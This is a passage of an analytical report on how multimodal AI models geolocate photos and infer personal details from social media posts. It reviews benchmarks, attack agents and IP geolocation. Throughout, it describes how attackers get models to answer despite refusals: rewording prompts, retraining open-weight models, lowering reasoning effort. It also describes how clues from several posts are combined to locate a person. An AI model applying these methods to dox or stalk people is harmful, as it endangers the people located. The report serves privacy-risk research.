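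Models sometimes decline to answer. In DoxBench, the share of photos that got a usable top-1 answer ranged from under 10% for one version of Claude Sonnet 4 to almost 89% for Llama 4 Maverick. Unusable answers included replies in the wrong format as well as refusals. When the researchers changed the prompt, Claude Opus 4 gave usable answers for 94% of the photos on which it had previously given none, and GPT-4o did so for 74%. Those answers were usually imprecise, with fewer than 4% of Claude's falling within 1,850 feet of the true location, so the attacker more often learned a rough area than an address.

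Refusals can also depend on cues in the picture. Zhang and colleagues found that a visible watermark forbidding geolocation led models to refuse, but the watermark works only on models that tend to follow such notices.

Most of these limits don't apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The attacker needs no account, and no company sees his photos. He can retrain the copy until it stops refusing, and the developer can't withdraw or update it. Luo and colleagues include such models in what they call a "fully black-box setting" because their attacker uses only the models' inputs and outputs, though he could also inspect the internals of an open-weight model.

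In DoxBench, this freedom came with lower accuracy. The single best guess from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, was within 1,850 feet of the true location for 7.5% of photos, compared with 19.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its median error was about 31 km, compared with less than 5 km for Gemini. Both models date from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the models available now.

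An attacker who uses an open-weight model doesn't always escape oversight. Many people use these models through hosting companies, which can keep records and refuse requests. An attacker who runs the model on his own computer avoids the host but loses the built-in web search. If he connects a search engine, the search company will see his queries.

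## What photos alone reveal to this attacker

A model asked where a single photo was taken seldom finds the exact house, but it often gets close. The best models in DoxBench placed almost one photo in five within 1,850 feet of the camera, about three times as often as ordinary people did. In the GeoTrace test, which used photos from around the world, the better of two models placed about a quarter within 1 km. Both results depend heavily on which photos the researchers chose and which answers they counted.

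### DoxBench: 500 photos from California

Luo and colleagues took their photos with iPhones, which recorded the coordinates used for scoring. They worked in California partly because its privacy law defines precise geolocation, which gave them a threshold for scoring. Collecting photos in Europe would also have cost more and raised harder legal questions.

The photos fall into three risk levels, based on how much harm a correct guess would do, not how likely one is. The lowest level covers photos of an identifiable person in a public place. The middle level covers photos of private property with no identifiable person. The highest level covers photos of an identifiable person on private property, such as a woman on her own porch.

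The model answers with an address, Google's geocoding service converts it to coordinates, and the researchers measure the distance from those coordinates to the camera's location. They report the mean and median error, the share of photos that got a usable answer, and the share of guesses within 1,850 feet. A circle with that radius covers almost exactly one square kilometre, so in a city even a "precise" guess leaves the attacker with many possible homes.

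GPT-5's single best guess fell inside the circle for 17.40% of the photos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did for 19.73%. A comparison group of 268 non-experts reached 6.01%. With three guesses, GPT-5's rate rose to 22.03%.

These percentages fit about 450 photos, not 500. GPT-5's top-1 rate is 79 out of 454, and Gemini's is 88 out of 446. The 46 photos of reflections, which have their own results table, may account for most of the missing photos. Gemini's nine extra hits are too few to rank it above GPT-5. With two additional guesses, GPT-5 got 21 more hits, but the attacker would have three times as many places to check.

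The percentages also count unanswered photos as failures, which is reasonable for measuring overall risk but understates how accurate the answers are when the attacker gets one. GPT-5 gave a usable answer for 356 photos (78.41%). About 22% of those answers were within 1,850 feet of the true location, and the median error was 4.35 km.

Comparing the models with non-experts suits this threat model because the attacker is a non-expert too. The comparison shows that a model gives him an ability he probably lacks, but it doesn't cover people who geolocate photos for a living.

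The models' accuracy fell as the risk level rose, and was lowest on the photos where a correct answer would do the most harm. This is probably because public places tend to have shop names and distinctive buildings, while suburban front gardens look much alike. The trend is only mildly reassuring for any particular person, since a porch with a legible street sign behind it could be easier to locate than a park.

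The models rarely identified the right street. The researchers checked each guess against US census areas, using tracts as a stand-in for neighbourhoods and blocks for streets. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the right tract for 84 photos and the right block for 32. OpenAI's o3 got the right tract for 71 and the right block for 34, so each model found the right block for about 7% of the photos.

On the 46 photos whose clues appear mainly in reflections in windows, car bodies and similar surfaces, o3's median error was 4.71 km, compared with 5.46 km in the main test. It found the right neighbourhood for six of them and the right block for two. A 2025 model without zoom or search could therefore use the method that Ena Matsuoka's attacker described to police, but it rarely narrowed the location to a street.

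### Where the 99% figure comes from

Xu and colleagues attribute a success rate of up to 99% to DoxBench, but that figure isn't a share of photos in either version of the paper.

The first version, from April 2025, contains a much smaller test. Luo and colleagues tested o3 on 50 images from Google Maps, and it placed 60% within a mile and 84% within five miles. They tried four wordings of the question and kept the answer closest to the true location, which an attacker couldn't do without already knowing that location. The later version seems to use the same 50 images, with one wording assigned to each at random. With its tools switched on, o3 had a median error of 1.09 km, so more than half of its guesses were within a mile. The original 60% may therefore not have been much too high.

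The 99.02% for metropolitan areas appears only in the later version. It apparently excludes some photos that o3 answered, as well as the ones it didn't. Judging by the answer rate, o3 answered about 362 photos, but no whole number of correct answers out of 362 comes to 99.02%. This is because the researchers filtered out statistical outliers, according to the table's caption. The figure fits 303 correct answers out of 306, so the filter probably removed around 56 answers with unusually large errors.

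Some of those 56 could still have been in the right metropolitan area, since the Los Angeles area is large enough for a guess to be 50 km off and still fall inside it. Depending on how many were, o3 named the right area for between 68% and 80% of all the photos, which is a strong result but well below 99%. The same table lists GPT-4o at 100% accuracy at this level, although it answered only 13% of the photos.

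Naming the right city was much harder. When Xu and colleagues tested models on unprotected DoxBench photos, o3 got the city right for 28.64%, GPT-5 for 32.16% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 44.57%. At street level, all three scored between 12% and 14%. Zhang and colleagues also tested models on DoxBench and found that city accuracy was typically below 24%.

Much of the gap between the metropolitan and city results must come from municipal boundaries, since "Los Angeles" is the right metropolitan area but the wrong city for a photo from Santa Monica. The teams also worded their questions and judged answers differently.

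### The GLARE score

Luo and colleagues wanted a single number that combines how often a model answers with how close its answers are. Their score, GLARE, is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In this case, the attacker learns whether the model answers and what the answer is, and the uncertainty is about where the photographer stood. The equal weight that the calculation gives to every part of Earth's land is called a uniform prior. The closed formula is:

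GLARE = H(R) + v × log₂(A₀ ÷ (π × d₅₀ × d̄))

Here v is the share of photos with a usable answer, A₀ is Earth's land area of 148 million square kilometres, d₅₀ is the median error and d̄ is the mean error. The expression π × d₅₀ × d̄ is the area of a circle whose radius is the geometric mean of the two errors. The researchers combined them because a few enormous misses can dominate the mean. The remaining term, H(R), is the entropy of the choice between answering and not answering:

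H(R) = −v × log₂(v) − (1 − v) × log₂(1 − v)

It is zero for a model that always answers and reaches its maximum of one bit for a model that answers half the time.

For GPT-5's single best guesses, the answer rate v is 0.7841, the median error is 4.35 km and the mean error is 11.26 km. H(R) is about 0.75 bits. The circle has a radius of 7.0 km and an area of about 154 square kilometres, and Earth's land area is about 962,000 times as large. The base-2 logarithm of 962,000 is 19.88. Multiplying this by v gives 15.58, and adding H(R) gives 16.34 bits.

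The paper multiplies its figures by 100 but still labels them as bits, so readers need to divide them by 100 before comparing GLARE with other information measures.

H(R) is also an upper bound on what the attacker learns about the location from whether the model answers. The attacker learns something this way only if the model answers more readily for some places than others. A model that decided at random, with even odds, whether to answer would still get the full bit from this term, even though its decisions revealed nothing. The effect is small for GPT-5, which still scores 15.58 bits without the term. For GPT-4o, which seldom answered, the term supplies about 14% of the score.

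A bigger problem with reading GLARE as a measure of danger is how heavily it weights the answer rate. If GPT-5 answered for every photo and its errors stayed the same, its score would rise from 16.34 to 19.88 bits. To gain as much through accuracy alone, it would have to cut its errors almost fivefold. The table shows the effect on other models' single best guesses, with GLARE converted back to true bits.

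| Model | Answer rate | Median error | Mean error | Right neighbourhood | Right street | GLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.63 km | 14.75 km | 84 photos | 32 photos | 17.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.07 km | 15.24 km | 64 photos | 27 photos | 16.5 |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.46 km | 13.56 km | 71 photos | 34 photos | 16.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.86 km | 166.61 km | 31 photos | 17 photos | 12.2 |
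| o4-mini | 53.8% | 7.04 km | 15.64 km | 57 photos | 24 photos | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.40 km | 2.01 km | 29 photos | 15 photos | 3.9 |

Llama 4 Maverick scores higher than o4-mini, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that open models can expose more sensitive location information than some closed ones. But o4-mini correctly identified more neighbourhoods and streets, so it would have been more useful to a stalker trying to find someone's street.

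An attacker could rely most on GPT-4o's answers, even though it has the lowest score in the table. It gave an answer for about 58 photos and got the neighbourhood right for half of them, compared with 22% of the photos Gemini answered. GPT-4o may have answered only the easy ones, but that would still help the attacker, because he could concentrate on the photos that got an answer.

The attacker couldn't use the circle in the formula as a search area, because its radius comes from the true errors, which he doesn't know, and some of the locations lie outside it. The published distances also appear to leave out the outliers. If including them raised GPT-5's mean error tenfold, its score would fall by about 2.6 bits. GLARE is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but the median error and the share of precise hits are better measures of the risk to a person.

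### Photos from the rest of the world

Shi and colleagues built their test partly to cover places beyond California. Of its 525 outdoor photos, 199 are from North America, 110 from Asia, 76 from Europe, 61 from Latin America, 40 from Oceania and 39 from Africa. They are split among natural, urban and residential scenes and pictures of people.

GeoTrace located 58.48% of these photos to within 25 km and 25.71% to within 1 km when it used Gemini-3-Flash. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 48.38% and 16.95%. Gemini's median error was 9.24 km, but its mean error was 521 km because a minority of guesses were in the wrong country or on the wrong continent.

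The rate within 1 km looks better than the best DoxBench result, but a 1 km radius covers more than three times the area of a 1,850-foot radius. The tests also used different photos and models, so comparing them can't show whether photos are easier to locate in California than in the rest of the world.

GeoTrace succeeds partly because of how it prompts the model. It first has the model list clues without guessing, then narrow the location from country to street using web searches. Using GPT-5-mini, Shi and colleagues compared GeoTrace with simpler approaches. When asked a plain question, the model placed 7.62% of the photos within 1 km of the correct location. Adding web search raised this to 11.05%, and GeoTrace reached 16.95%.

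At city level (within 25 km), adding web search to the plain question slightly lowered its success rate, from 39.24% to 37.52%. GeoMiner, the two-model attack from the DoxBench paper, did almost as well as GeoTrace, with 48.00% against 48.38%. GeoTrace therefore offers little extra help to an attacker who wants only the city, but a good deal to one who wants the street. The comparison used only GPT-5-mini, so it's unclear how well Gemini-3-Flash would have done with a plain question.

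The clues in Gemini's reasoning also varied with how precisely it located the photo. For photos it placed within 1 km, the clues often included signs, small street fixtures (65.7%), building design (55.9%) and road features (54.5%). For photos it placed only roughly, they were more often the type of environment (79.7%), plants (75.4%) and climate (75.4%). This makes sense because a particular shop sign may exist on only one street, while palm trees grow in many countries.

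A model's written reasoning doesn't prove which clues it depended on, and the analysis left out the photos the model got wrong. Covering a clue and asking again is a better test. Luo and colleagues did this with a photo in which o3 had identified a lakeside church in Suzhou, China. When they covered a steel cross, o3 could name only the city. In other photos, it still reached the right answer from the remaining clues.

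Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the choice of photos matters. They gave each of 1,000 photos, drawn mainly from Flickr, a difficulty score before testing. A photo started with 50 points, gained up to 30 for a landmark and up to 20 for visible text, and lost points for poor quality or an indoor setting. By this measure, 450 of the photos were difficult or worse.

Without their agent, o3 named the right city for 58.0% of the easy photos, 30.2% of the moderate ones and 9.7% of the difficult ones. Overall, it got the city right for about 28% of the photos and the country for about 52%. When Xu and colleagues tested o3 on DoxBench, it got the country right for 97.7% of the photos but the city for only about 29%. o3 easily recognised the United States, perhaps helped by the wording of the question, but this did little to help it find the right city.

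GEO-Detective, an agent built by Zhang and colleagues, got o3 to answer more often. On difficult photos, the share with no answer fell from 45.8% to 22.6%, or about 81 more answers. But the number of photos placed in the right country rose by only about 16, and in the right city by about seven. An attacker who gets a model to guess when it otherwise wouldn't answer will therefore get mostly wrong guesses.

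Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) came out of a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, with researchers from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology. Based on its own geolocation tests, it concludes more broadly that models can now determine where "any given photo" was taken with striking speed and accuracy. "Any" is too strong for the models in GeoTrace and GEO-Detective, which missed the city for a large share of ordinary photos. All of these tests provide good support for the report's other main point, that removing GPS data no longer hides a location.

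### Tests with late-2026 models

DoxBench and GeoTrace tested models from 2025 or earlier, and GeoTrace used small, cheap ones. An attacker in late 2026 has better models, and the limited evidence suggests that models have improved at this task.

Bellingcat has repeatedly tested how well AI models geolocate photos. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, published by the investigative journalism network GIJN, describes 500 tests that Bellingcat ran in June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini-high was the clear winner, but Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the language models. At the time, an attacker who picked a chatbot at random would often have done better with Google Lens.

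In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested the claim for Bellingcat. They found big improvements but concluded that people remain key to geolocation.

Bellingcat has to be right before it publishes, so a person must check the model's answer against maps and other images. A stalker also benefits from checking, but a phisher may not bother. Because the models have improved, the 2025 percentages from DoxBench and GeoTrace are better treated as what an attacker could already do that year than as a current limit.

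Anthropic's claim and GeoTrace both cover only outdoor photos. DoxBench includes some indoor photos, but only from public places. The evidence therefore largely leaves out the most common private pictures, those taken in people's kitchens or bedrooms. These probably reveal less on average, but a view through a window could reveal more.

### How the test photos differ from real posts

None of these studies used a random sample of the photos people post, so their percentages aren't the chance that an attacker can locate a typical selfie. Some differences between the test photos and real posts raise the percentages, and others lower them.

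Staging probably makes DoxBench easier, since many real selfies show a face and a blurred wall rather than a house number or a licence plate. Zhang and colleagues rated most DoxBench photos as easy or moderate, while 45% of their Flickr photos were difficult or worse on the same scale. A study of photos from willing users' actual accounts would give a more realistic rate.

DoxBench is also limited by its focus on California. American streets appear in many online photos, so models may locate them more accurately than streets in, say, Chad. Luo and colleagues tried to show that the risk extends beyond California by testing 50 extra Street View images from cities including New York, Boston and Columbus. They report more leakage there than in California, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 placed 11 of the 48 images it answered within 1,850 feet (23%), about the same as its 22% for the California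 photos it answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed seven of 50 (14%), compared with 23% of the California photos it answered. Some of the extra images were also from California, in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

GeoTrace covers far more of the world, but the models may have seen some of its photos during training. Shi and colleagues took 382 of the 525 photos (73%) from older public collections. If the models saw these photos alongside their captions or coordinates, they could have answered correctly from memory. The other 143 photos are newer, with 46 from the team's own members and 97 from DoxBench. The published results pool all the sources. Comparing accuracy on the newer and older photos would give a rough idea of the problem, although the newer photos might also be easier or harder for other reasons.

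o3 may also have seen GEO-Detective's Flickr photos in training. Zhang and colleagues reply that this would help o3 equally with and without their agent, so it can't explain the agent's advantage. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but the absolute figures, which are the ones that matter for judging the risk to a person, could still be inflated. DoxBench is stronger on this point because its photos were new when the team tested them.

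Other choices make the tests harder than real life. Shi and colleagues removed landmarks, but people pose in front of them. Most of the DoxBench results come from models without search, although turning it on helped o3 considerably. The DoxBench researchers also count a refusal as a failure, but a real attacker could rephrase the question or try another model.

These biases don't cancel out neatly, and nobody has measured their combined size. The evidence does support the narrower claim that in California in 2025, a stranger who knew nothing about the photographer could already place an outdoor photo with some visible surroundings to within a few kilometres about half the time, and to within walking distance for a substantial minority of these photos.

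### Facts other than location

Location gets most of the attention, but a photo can reveal other things about the person who posted it. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), before reasoning models were available. They labelled online images with personal attributes of the people who posted them, and chose images where the clues didn't come from a direct depiction of a person. The best of seven models inferred the attributes with up to 77.6% accuracy, and more generally capable models did better.

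A cluttered desk or a view from a balcony can therefore reveal something about its owner even if she never appears in a photo. The accuracy figure isn't comparable with the location results, because choosing between a few categories, such as male and female, is far easier than picking a point on the globe. The figure also covers only images that a human could work out a label for, so the rate for all posted photos would probably be lower.

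An attacker can infer other attributes from a location. The US Census Bureau publishes figures on income, age and household type for each census tract, the unit DoxBench uses for a neighbourhood. If a model identifies the right tract from a photo of someone's home, the attacker can use those figures to estimate the household's income. The estimate may be wrong for that family, but it would be good enough for a fraudster deciding which of a thousand strangers to target.

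## Adding the rest of the public account

The tests so far mostly gave a model one photo at a time, without a caption, a date or any other posts. An attacker limited to public data can use all of these and so can know far more than the minimal-information attacker.

*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker of this kind. He may read every public post on an account and use ordinary tools such as text recognition, web search and map search, but he can't use private databases or platform logs, and he doesn't break into anything. He sees captions, hashtags, posting times and, on some platforms, a region based on the user's IP address. The region may be wrong, for example if the user has a VPN, but it gives him a rough version of information that the DoxBench attacker explicitly lacks.

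The account's other posts count as auxiliary information if the attacker is targeting a single photo, but not if he is targeting the whole account. Two papers could therefore both describe an attacker with "no auxiliary information", even if one attacker has a single picture and the other has ten years of posts.

### How weak clues combine

Suppose a woman lives in a city with 40 districts and posts three photos over a few months. The first shows a tram passing her kitchen window, and trams run through ten of the districts. The second shows a canal that the caption describes as "five minutes from my door", and the canal also passes through ten districts. The third shows a poster in her stairwell for the local Thursday market, and ten districts have a market on Thursdays. Any one of these photos leaves an attacker with ten possible districts, but only one district has a tram, the canal and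 a Thursday market.

This narrowing is fairly typical of unrelated clues. Of the ten districts with trams, about three would also have the canal, and one or two of those would have the market. Each clue cuts the options to a quarter, which is two bits in the units GLARE uses. Singling out one district in 40 takes only about 5.3 bits.

The method can fail in several ways. If the trams follow the canal, the second photo adds almost nothing to the first. A photo may also show the wrong place, such as a friend's kitchen, and the clues then point to the wrong district or to none. Even an attacker who reads each clue correctly 80% of the time gets all three right only about half the time.

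The same effect is why postal code, gender and date of birth together single out so many Americans, 87% of the population by a figure cited in *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that tools for judging the privacy of photos should account for such combinations, and proposes a severity score that partly does. However, the score always ranks one more serious detail above any number of less serious ones. A full name therefore outranks the combination of postal code, birth date and gender, although many people share a name and few share all three other details.

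*Hiding in Plain Sight* includes a test in which a model combines three photos from one post, all taken within 25 metres of each other. Extra photos of the same place may show a sign that isn't visible in the first, but they can't connect a person's home with her workplace or her routine. The attacker needs posts from different parts of her life to do that.

### SopriBench and its exposure score

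Peng and colleagues built a benchmark called SopriBench to measure how much private information a whole account gives away. It contains 50 invented users, with 500 posts and 1,569 images in total. The team first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese platform, to learn how private details turn up in ordinary posts. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a hidden profile for each invented user, covering 28 attributes such as home address, income and health. They also used it to plan which facts each account would leak and to write ten posts containing the clues. An image generator made the pictures, and seven people corrected them.

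In one example, a Hong Kong legal specialist posts about her crowded morning commute. The picture shows a clock reading 08:45 and a folder in her bag with her old university's name on it, neither of which she mentions in the caption.

The accounts leak 781 facts, or about 16 per user. Peng and colleagues label 63.4% of them "cross-post", meaning that an attacker has to combine evidence from several posts. Under a separate difficulty rating, only 50.7% require two or more posts. The two definitions look equivalent, so it is unclear why the counts differ by about 100 facts. Both shares reflect how the team planned the accounts, not how often real accounts leak facts this way, and Peng and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

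Their privacy exposure score gives an attacker more credit for precise answers and for sensitive facts:

PES = Σ(gⱼ × sⱼ) ÷ Σsⱼ

For each leaked fact j, g is the precision of the attacker's answer, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (fully specific), and s is the fact's sensitivity, from 1 to 5. Sensitivity depends on the value as well as the type of fact, so "undercover police officer" rates higher than "teacher".

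Suppose an account leaks a home address with a sensitivity of 4 and a hobby with a sensitivity of 1. One attacker gets the hobby right but finds only the city of the address, which might have a precision of 0.4. His score is (0.4 × 4 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5, or 0.52. Another attacker misses the hobby but finds the full address, and scores 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Counting correct answers would rank the first attacker higher, although the second is much more dangerous.

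The score covers only the facts that the accounts were designed to leak. The profiles contain another 612 facts, and false claims about those don't lower an attacker's score, even though a real attacker could waste a lot of time on them.

### What Argus adds

Argus, Peng and colleagues' attack system, first skims every post and then lists possible conclusions, such as the target's home district or employer. It checks them one at a time with whichever tool seems useful, and keeps uncertain ones open in case a later post settles them. A shared record links each conclusion to the posts that support it.

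The table compares Argus with five simpler systems. The third column shows the share of leaked facts that each system got right at any level of precision.

| System | How it works | Facts at least partly right | Exposure score | Exposure score on cross-post facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextLLM | Reads all the text at once, without images | 34% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SelfDisc | Looks for disclosures in each post and merges them | 40% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
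| PostVLM | Reads the text and images of each post separately and merges the results | 49% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Holmes | Extracts visual clues and summarises them | 54% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| SingleAgent | One model with the same tools as Argus | 63% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Argus | Several models with tools and a shared record of clues | 71% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Argus beat SingleAgent by 0.11 overall (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.15) and by 0.17 on cross-post facts. In one case, a post showed the name of a housing development, but several cities had a development of that name. A later post showed a district name and a notice about property fees. SingleAgent could detect both clues without connecting them, while Argus used the later post to identify which development it was and inferred from the notice that the user lived there and was not just visiting.

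Argus also made about 46 model calls per account, compared with 7.5 for SingleAgent, and took 8.9 minutes rather than 4.8, so some of its advantage could come from the extra computation. But when the team removed only the shared record, Argus's score on cross-post facts fell from 0.56 to 0.38, slightly below SingleAgent's, which suggests that keeping track of clues matters a good deal.

Removing the step that verifies evidence raised the share of facts at least partly right from 71% to 74% but lowered the exposure score from 0.55 to 0.50. Without verification, the system made more vague guesses that happened to be right and fewer precise ones.

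The published figures for Argus are slightly inconsistent. Its scores in the four difficulty classes range from 0.56 to 0.66, but its overall score is 0.55. Every leaked fact belongs to one class, so a weighted average of the class scores can't be lower than the lowest one. The overall score may use a different averaging method, or one of the figures may be wrong. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the exact gaps between their scores.

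SingleAgent is a better guide than Argus to what an unskilled attacker could do in mid-2026, because it is close to an ordinary chatbot with tools. Peng and colleagues are withholding Argus's code and prompts from general release, so the attacker would have to build something similar himself.

### Invented users and model judges

Using invented accounts avoids testing on real people, and the correct answers are already known. But SopriBench's accounts probably reveal more per post than most real ones. Each has about 16 leaked facts in ten posts, while the real accounts the team studied averaged about 35 posts. Even those real accounts weren't typical, because the team found them by searching for things like boarding passes and work badges, and rejected accounts with little visible context. In an ordinary account, the attacker would have more posts to search and fewer clues in each.

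A planted clue also has a known solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the posts and handles the hardest images for Argus, and a model may be better at solving clues it wrote itself. Some facts were easier to guess than the team intended. TextLLM, which saw no images, scored 0.17 on facts whose clues were supposed to be in a single image.

The team asked 104 people whether the accounts looked real, and average ratings ranged from 3.48 to 3.94 out of 5. The paper describes people's ability to tell real photos from generated ones as near chance, based on a score of 0.44. But that score gives only half credit for a correct "probably", so 0.5 isn't the right benchmark for chance. When answers are counted as either right or wrong, people were correct 61% of the time.

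OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked the answers, and it is also the main model inside Argus, so it might favour reasoning like its own. To check, two people reviewed 546 of its decisions. Its decisions matched the final human verdict 94.0% of the time on whether an answer addressed the right attribute, and 91.2% of the time on precision. The ranking of the six systems stayed the same under human marking. This is good evidence that the judge didn't create Argus's lead, but it can't show that the lead would hold on real accounts.

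*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used real accounts instead. Models extracted details such as names, locations, affiliations and recent activities from 3,268 posts on 200 public Instagram profiles. Nobody planted those clues, but strangers' accounts don't come with an answer key, so it is easier to count the details a model extracts than to check whether they are true.

### Photos versus text

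None of the SopriBench results separates what the photos reveal from what the text reveals. Adding images seems to help, since PostVLM scored 0.33 and TextLLM scored 0.22. But PostVLM also reads the posts one by one, while TextLLM reads them all together, so images aren't the only difference. Peng and colleagues didn't test any system on the photos alone, so we can't tell from their results how much an attacker would lose if an account had no captions, dates or displayed region.

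Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, though they also have no photos-only test. They invented more than 500 profiles and asked six models to infer 12 attributes, first from the text and then from the text and images together. GPT-4o, which was one of the six, and a Qwen coding model scored the answers out of 100.

Images sharply raised the average score for some attributes, from 18.5 to 92.9 for sex and from 7.2 to 44.0 for age. The gain for sex is partly an artefact. Random guessing should be right about half the time, so a score of 18.5 suggests that the models often gave no usable answer when they had only text.

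For location, the average fell slightly, from 49.8 to 48.0, with two of the six models improving and four getting worse. The images came from an image generator working from descriptions of the posts, so this result doesn't show that real photos reveal little about where people live. A generated picture of "a café in Lyon" doesn't have to contain any real street in Lyon. A real photo might show a shop sign that the photo's owner never noticed, which is the kind of evidence that models used in DoxBench and GeoTrace.

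### Ten photos of one person

*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test without captions. Its dataset, PAPI, has ten photos from each of 251 volunteers in 31 occupations. It covers 12 attributes, including age, region, income, occupation, health and personality type, and the volunteers supplied the correct answers themselves.

The team's system, HolmesEye, describes each photo, compares photos in groups of three and combines the findings. It then queries the images again about anything still missing. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it averaged 90.5% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the same model with a single carefully written prompt. People averaged 75.5% and took about 11.5 minutes per target, while HolmesEye took less than 3.5 minutes.

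With the single prompt, Claude's score rose from 62.2% on five photos to 72.5% on seven and 79.7% on ten, but an eleventh photo raised it only to 80.1%. The volunteers had chosen their ten photos to hint at their attributes, so removing five took away deliberate clues. That choice probably also explains why the score levelled off after ten, so the levelling off doesn't show that ten photos are enough in general. The comparison may also mix two groups, because the ten-photo scores exactly match the main results for all 251 people, although the team describes this as a test on 50.

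It is harder to tell how much comparing the photos with each other helped. Without that stage, HolmesEye's average fell from 90.5% to 84.9%, and its score for occupation fell from 94.3% to 79.6%. But removing any other stage lowered the average by a similar amount, 4.2 to 5.5 points.

HolmesEye's 90.5% includes credit for inexact answers. For seven of the attributes, such as income level, a near miss earned partial credit. For four others, including region and occupation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how close each answer was. It was also the best-performing model, so it was scoring its own answers. Peng and colleagues' Holmes baseline follows the same general approach but scored only 0.38 on SopriBench. The data and scoring are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast shows how much a headline figure depends on both.

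PAPI comes closer than SopriBench to modeling an attacker with minimal information, but its photos weren't necessarily public. They came from personal collections, though some volunteers substituted similar public images to protect their privacy. Liu and colleagues also consider attackers who steal photos from phones or cloud storage. People may keep their most revealing pictures in a private album because they don't want to post them.

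### Which items belong to the same person

The platform has already grouped the posts on a single account, but an attacker with a loose pile of images would have to group them by person. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. It uses 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description, and sets tasks in English and Chinese. In some tasks, a model decides whether different images relate to the same person. In others, it follows a chain of evidence, for example by taking a patient's name from a medical report, finding a vehicle licence in the same name and reading the address on it.

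Many models did this well. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open-weight model, averaged 0.874 out of 1 across the reasoning tasks. A four-billion-parameter version, about an eighth of the size, scored 0.871. An attacker may therefore be able to link such documents on his own computer.

GPT-5 scored only 0.46, mainly because it refused about 45% of the tasks, and refusals counted as failures. When it did answer, it was right 91% of the time. That figure could overstate its accuracy if it refused the harder tasks, but it suggests that the low score came more from refusals than from lack of ability. GPT-5 refused about 68% of the tasks at its highest level of reasoning effort and 30% at its lowest, so an attacker could get more answers by lowering the reasoning effort.

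These tasks rely on much stronger links than a tram or a canal. Sun and colleagues connect the items through faces, names, fingerprints and ID numbers, which few people put in their holiday posts. The results show that models can match records that share an identifier, but not that they can tell whether a kitchen in a photo belongs to the woman who posted it or to her sister, which an attacker reading a real account would often need to know.

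The platform also groups a person's material only within a single account. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who finds someone's workplace on LinkedIn and her gym visits on a sports app. Together these reveal more about her movements than either does alone, but he can combine them only if he knows that both accounts are hers. He usually needs a name, a reused username or a link between the accounts to know that.

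## Adding an IP address or a list of friends

Some platforms label posts with a region, which they derive from the user's full IP address. An attacker who has the IP address itself, or who knows where the user's friends live, can often tell roughly where the user is before looking at any photos. Luo and colleagues excluded both kinds of information and didn't measure how much either would help.

### How an IP address becomes a place

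An IP address doesn't contain a location. Registries allocate addresses in blocks to internet providers, companies and universities, and commercial databases estimate where each block is in use. According to *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026), the estimates draw on registry records, routing data, location lists from network operators, and timing measurements. A database usually gives one location to a range of neighbouring addresses.

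The timing measurements rely on the speed of light in optical fibre, about 204 km per millisecond. If a computer in Sacramento contacts an address and gets a reply in two milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 408 km there and back, so the address is within 204 km of Sacramento. Measurements from other computers draw similar circles around their own locations, and the address must lie where all the circles overlap. Slow equipment can only make the circles too big, so the method can rule out a location but not confirm one.

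Marques and Gasser used such circles to check four databases. For 30 June 2026, the databases gave physically possible coordinates for 89% to 98% of IPv4 addresses, but only 71% to 85% of addresses in the newer IPv6 format. Both authors work for IPinfo, the database that did best in both formats. The test is also lenient, because an address that replies slowly could be almost anywhere on a continent.

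Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, measured the errors of four databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries. They knew each observation's location from either a RIPE Atlas device (a small probe that measures internet connections) or a school's GPS coordinates. Depending on the database, the median error was between 3 km and 16 km on fixed lines such as home broadband, and between 179 km and 207 km on mobile networks.

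Accuracy also varied by region. The databases were wrong by more than 100 km for 9% to 20% of locations in Europe and 8% to 22% in the Americas, but 53% to 61% in Asia and 66% to 72% in Africa. They named the wrong country less than 1% of the time. Even on fixed lines, the worst tenth of errors ran to hundreds of kilometres, and the attacker can't easily tell which estimates are that far off. MaxMind's free database gives an estimated error radius for each location, but 51% of its errors were larger than that radius.

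The fixed-line figures may overstate the databases' accuracy because, as Marques and Gasser point out, the locations of RIPE Atlas devices are public and a database could copy them. The mobile figures may be too pessimistic for a phone in a place like Los Angeles. Only about 1% of the Atlas devices are tagged as mobile, so most of the mobile data probably comes from the schools, which Nabi and colleagues added partly to cover poorer regions where databases do worse anyway.

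Subject to those cautions, a home broadband IP address locates a person about as precisely as a good model does from a photo, so an attacker who has the address doesn't need a photo. GPT-5's median error on the DoxBench photos it answered was 4.35 km, which is within the range for fixed lines.

### Who can obtain an IP address

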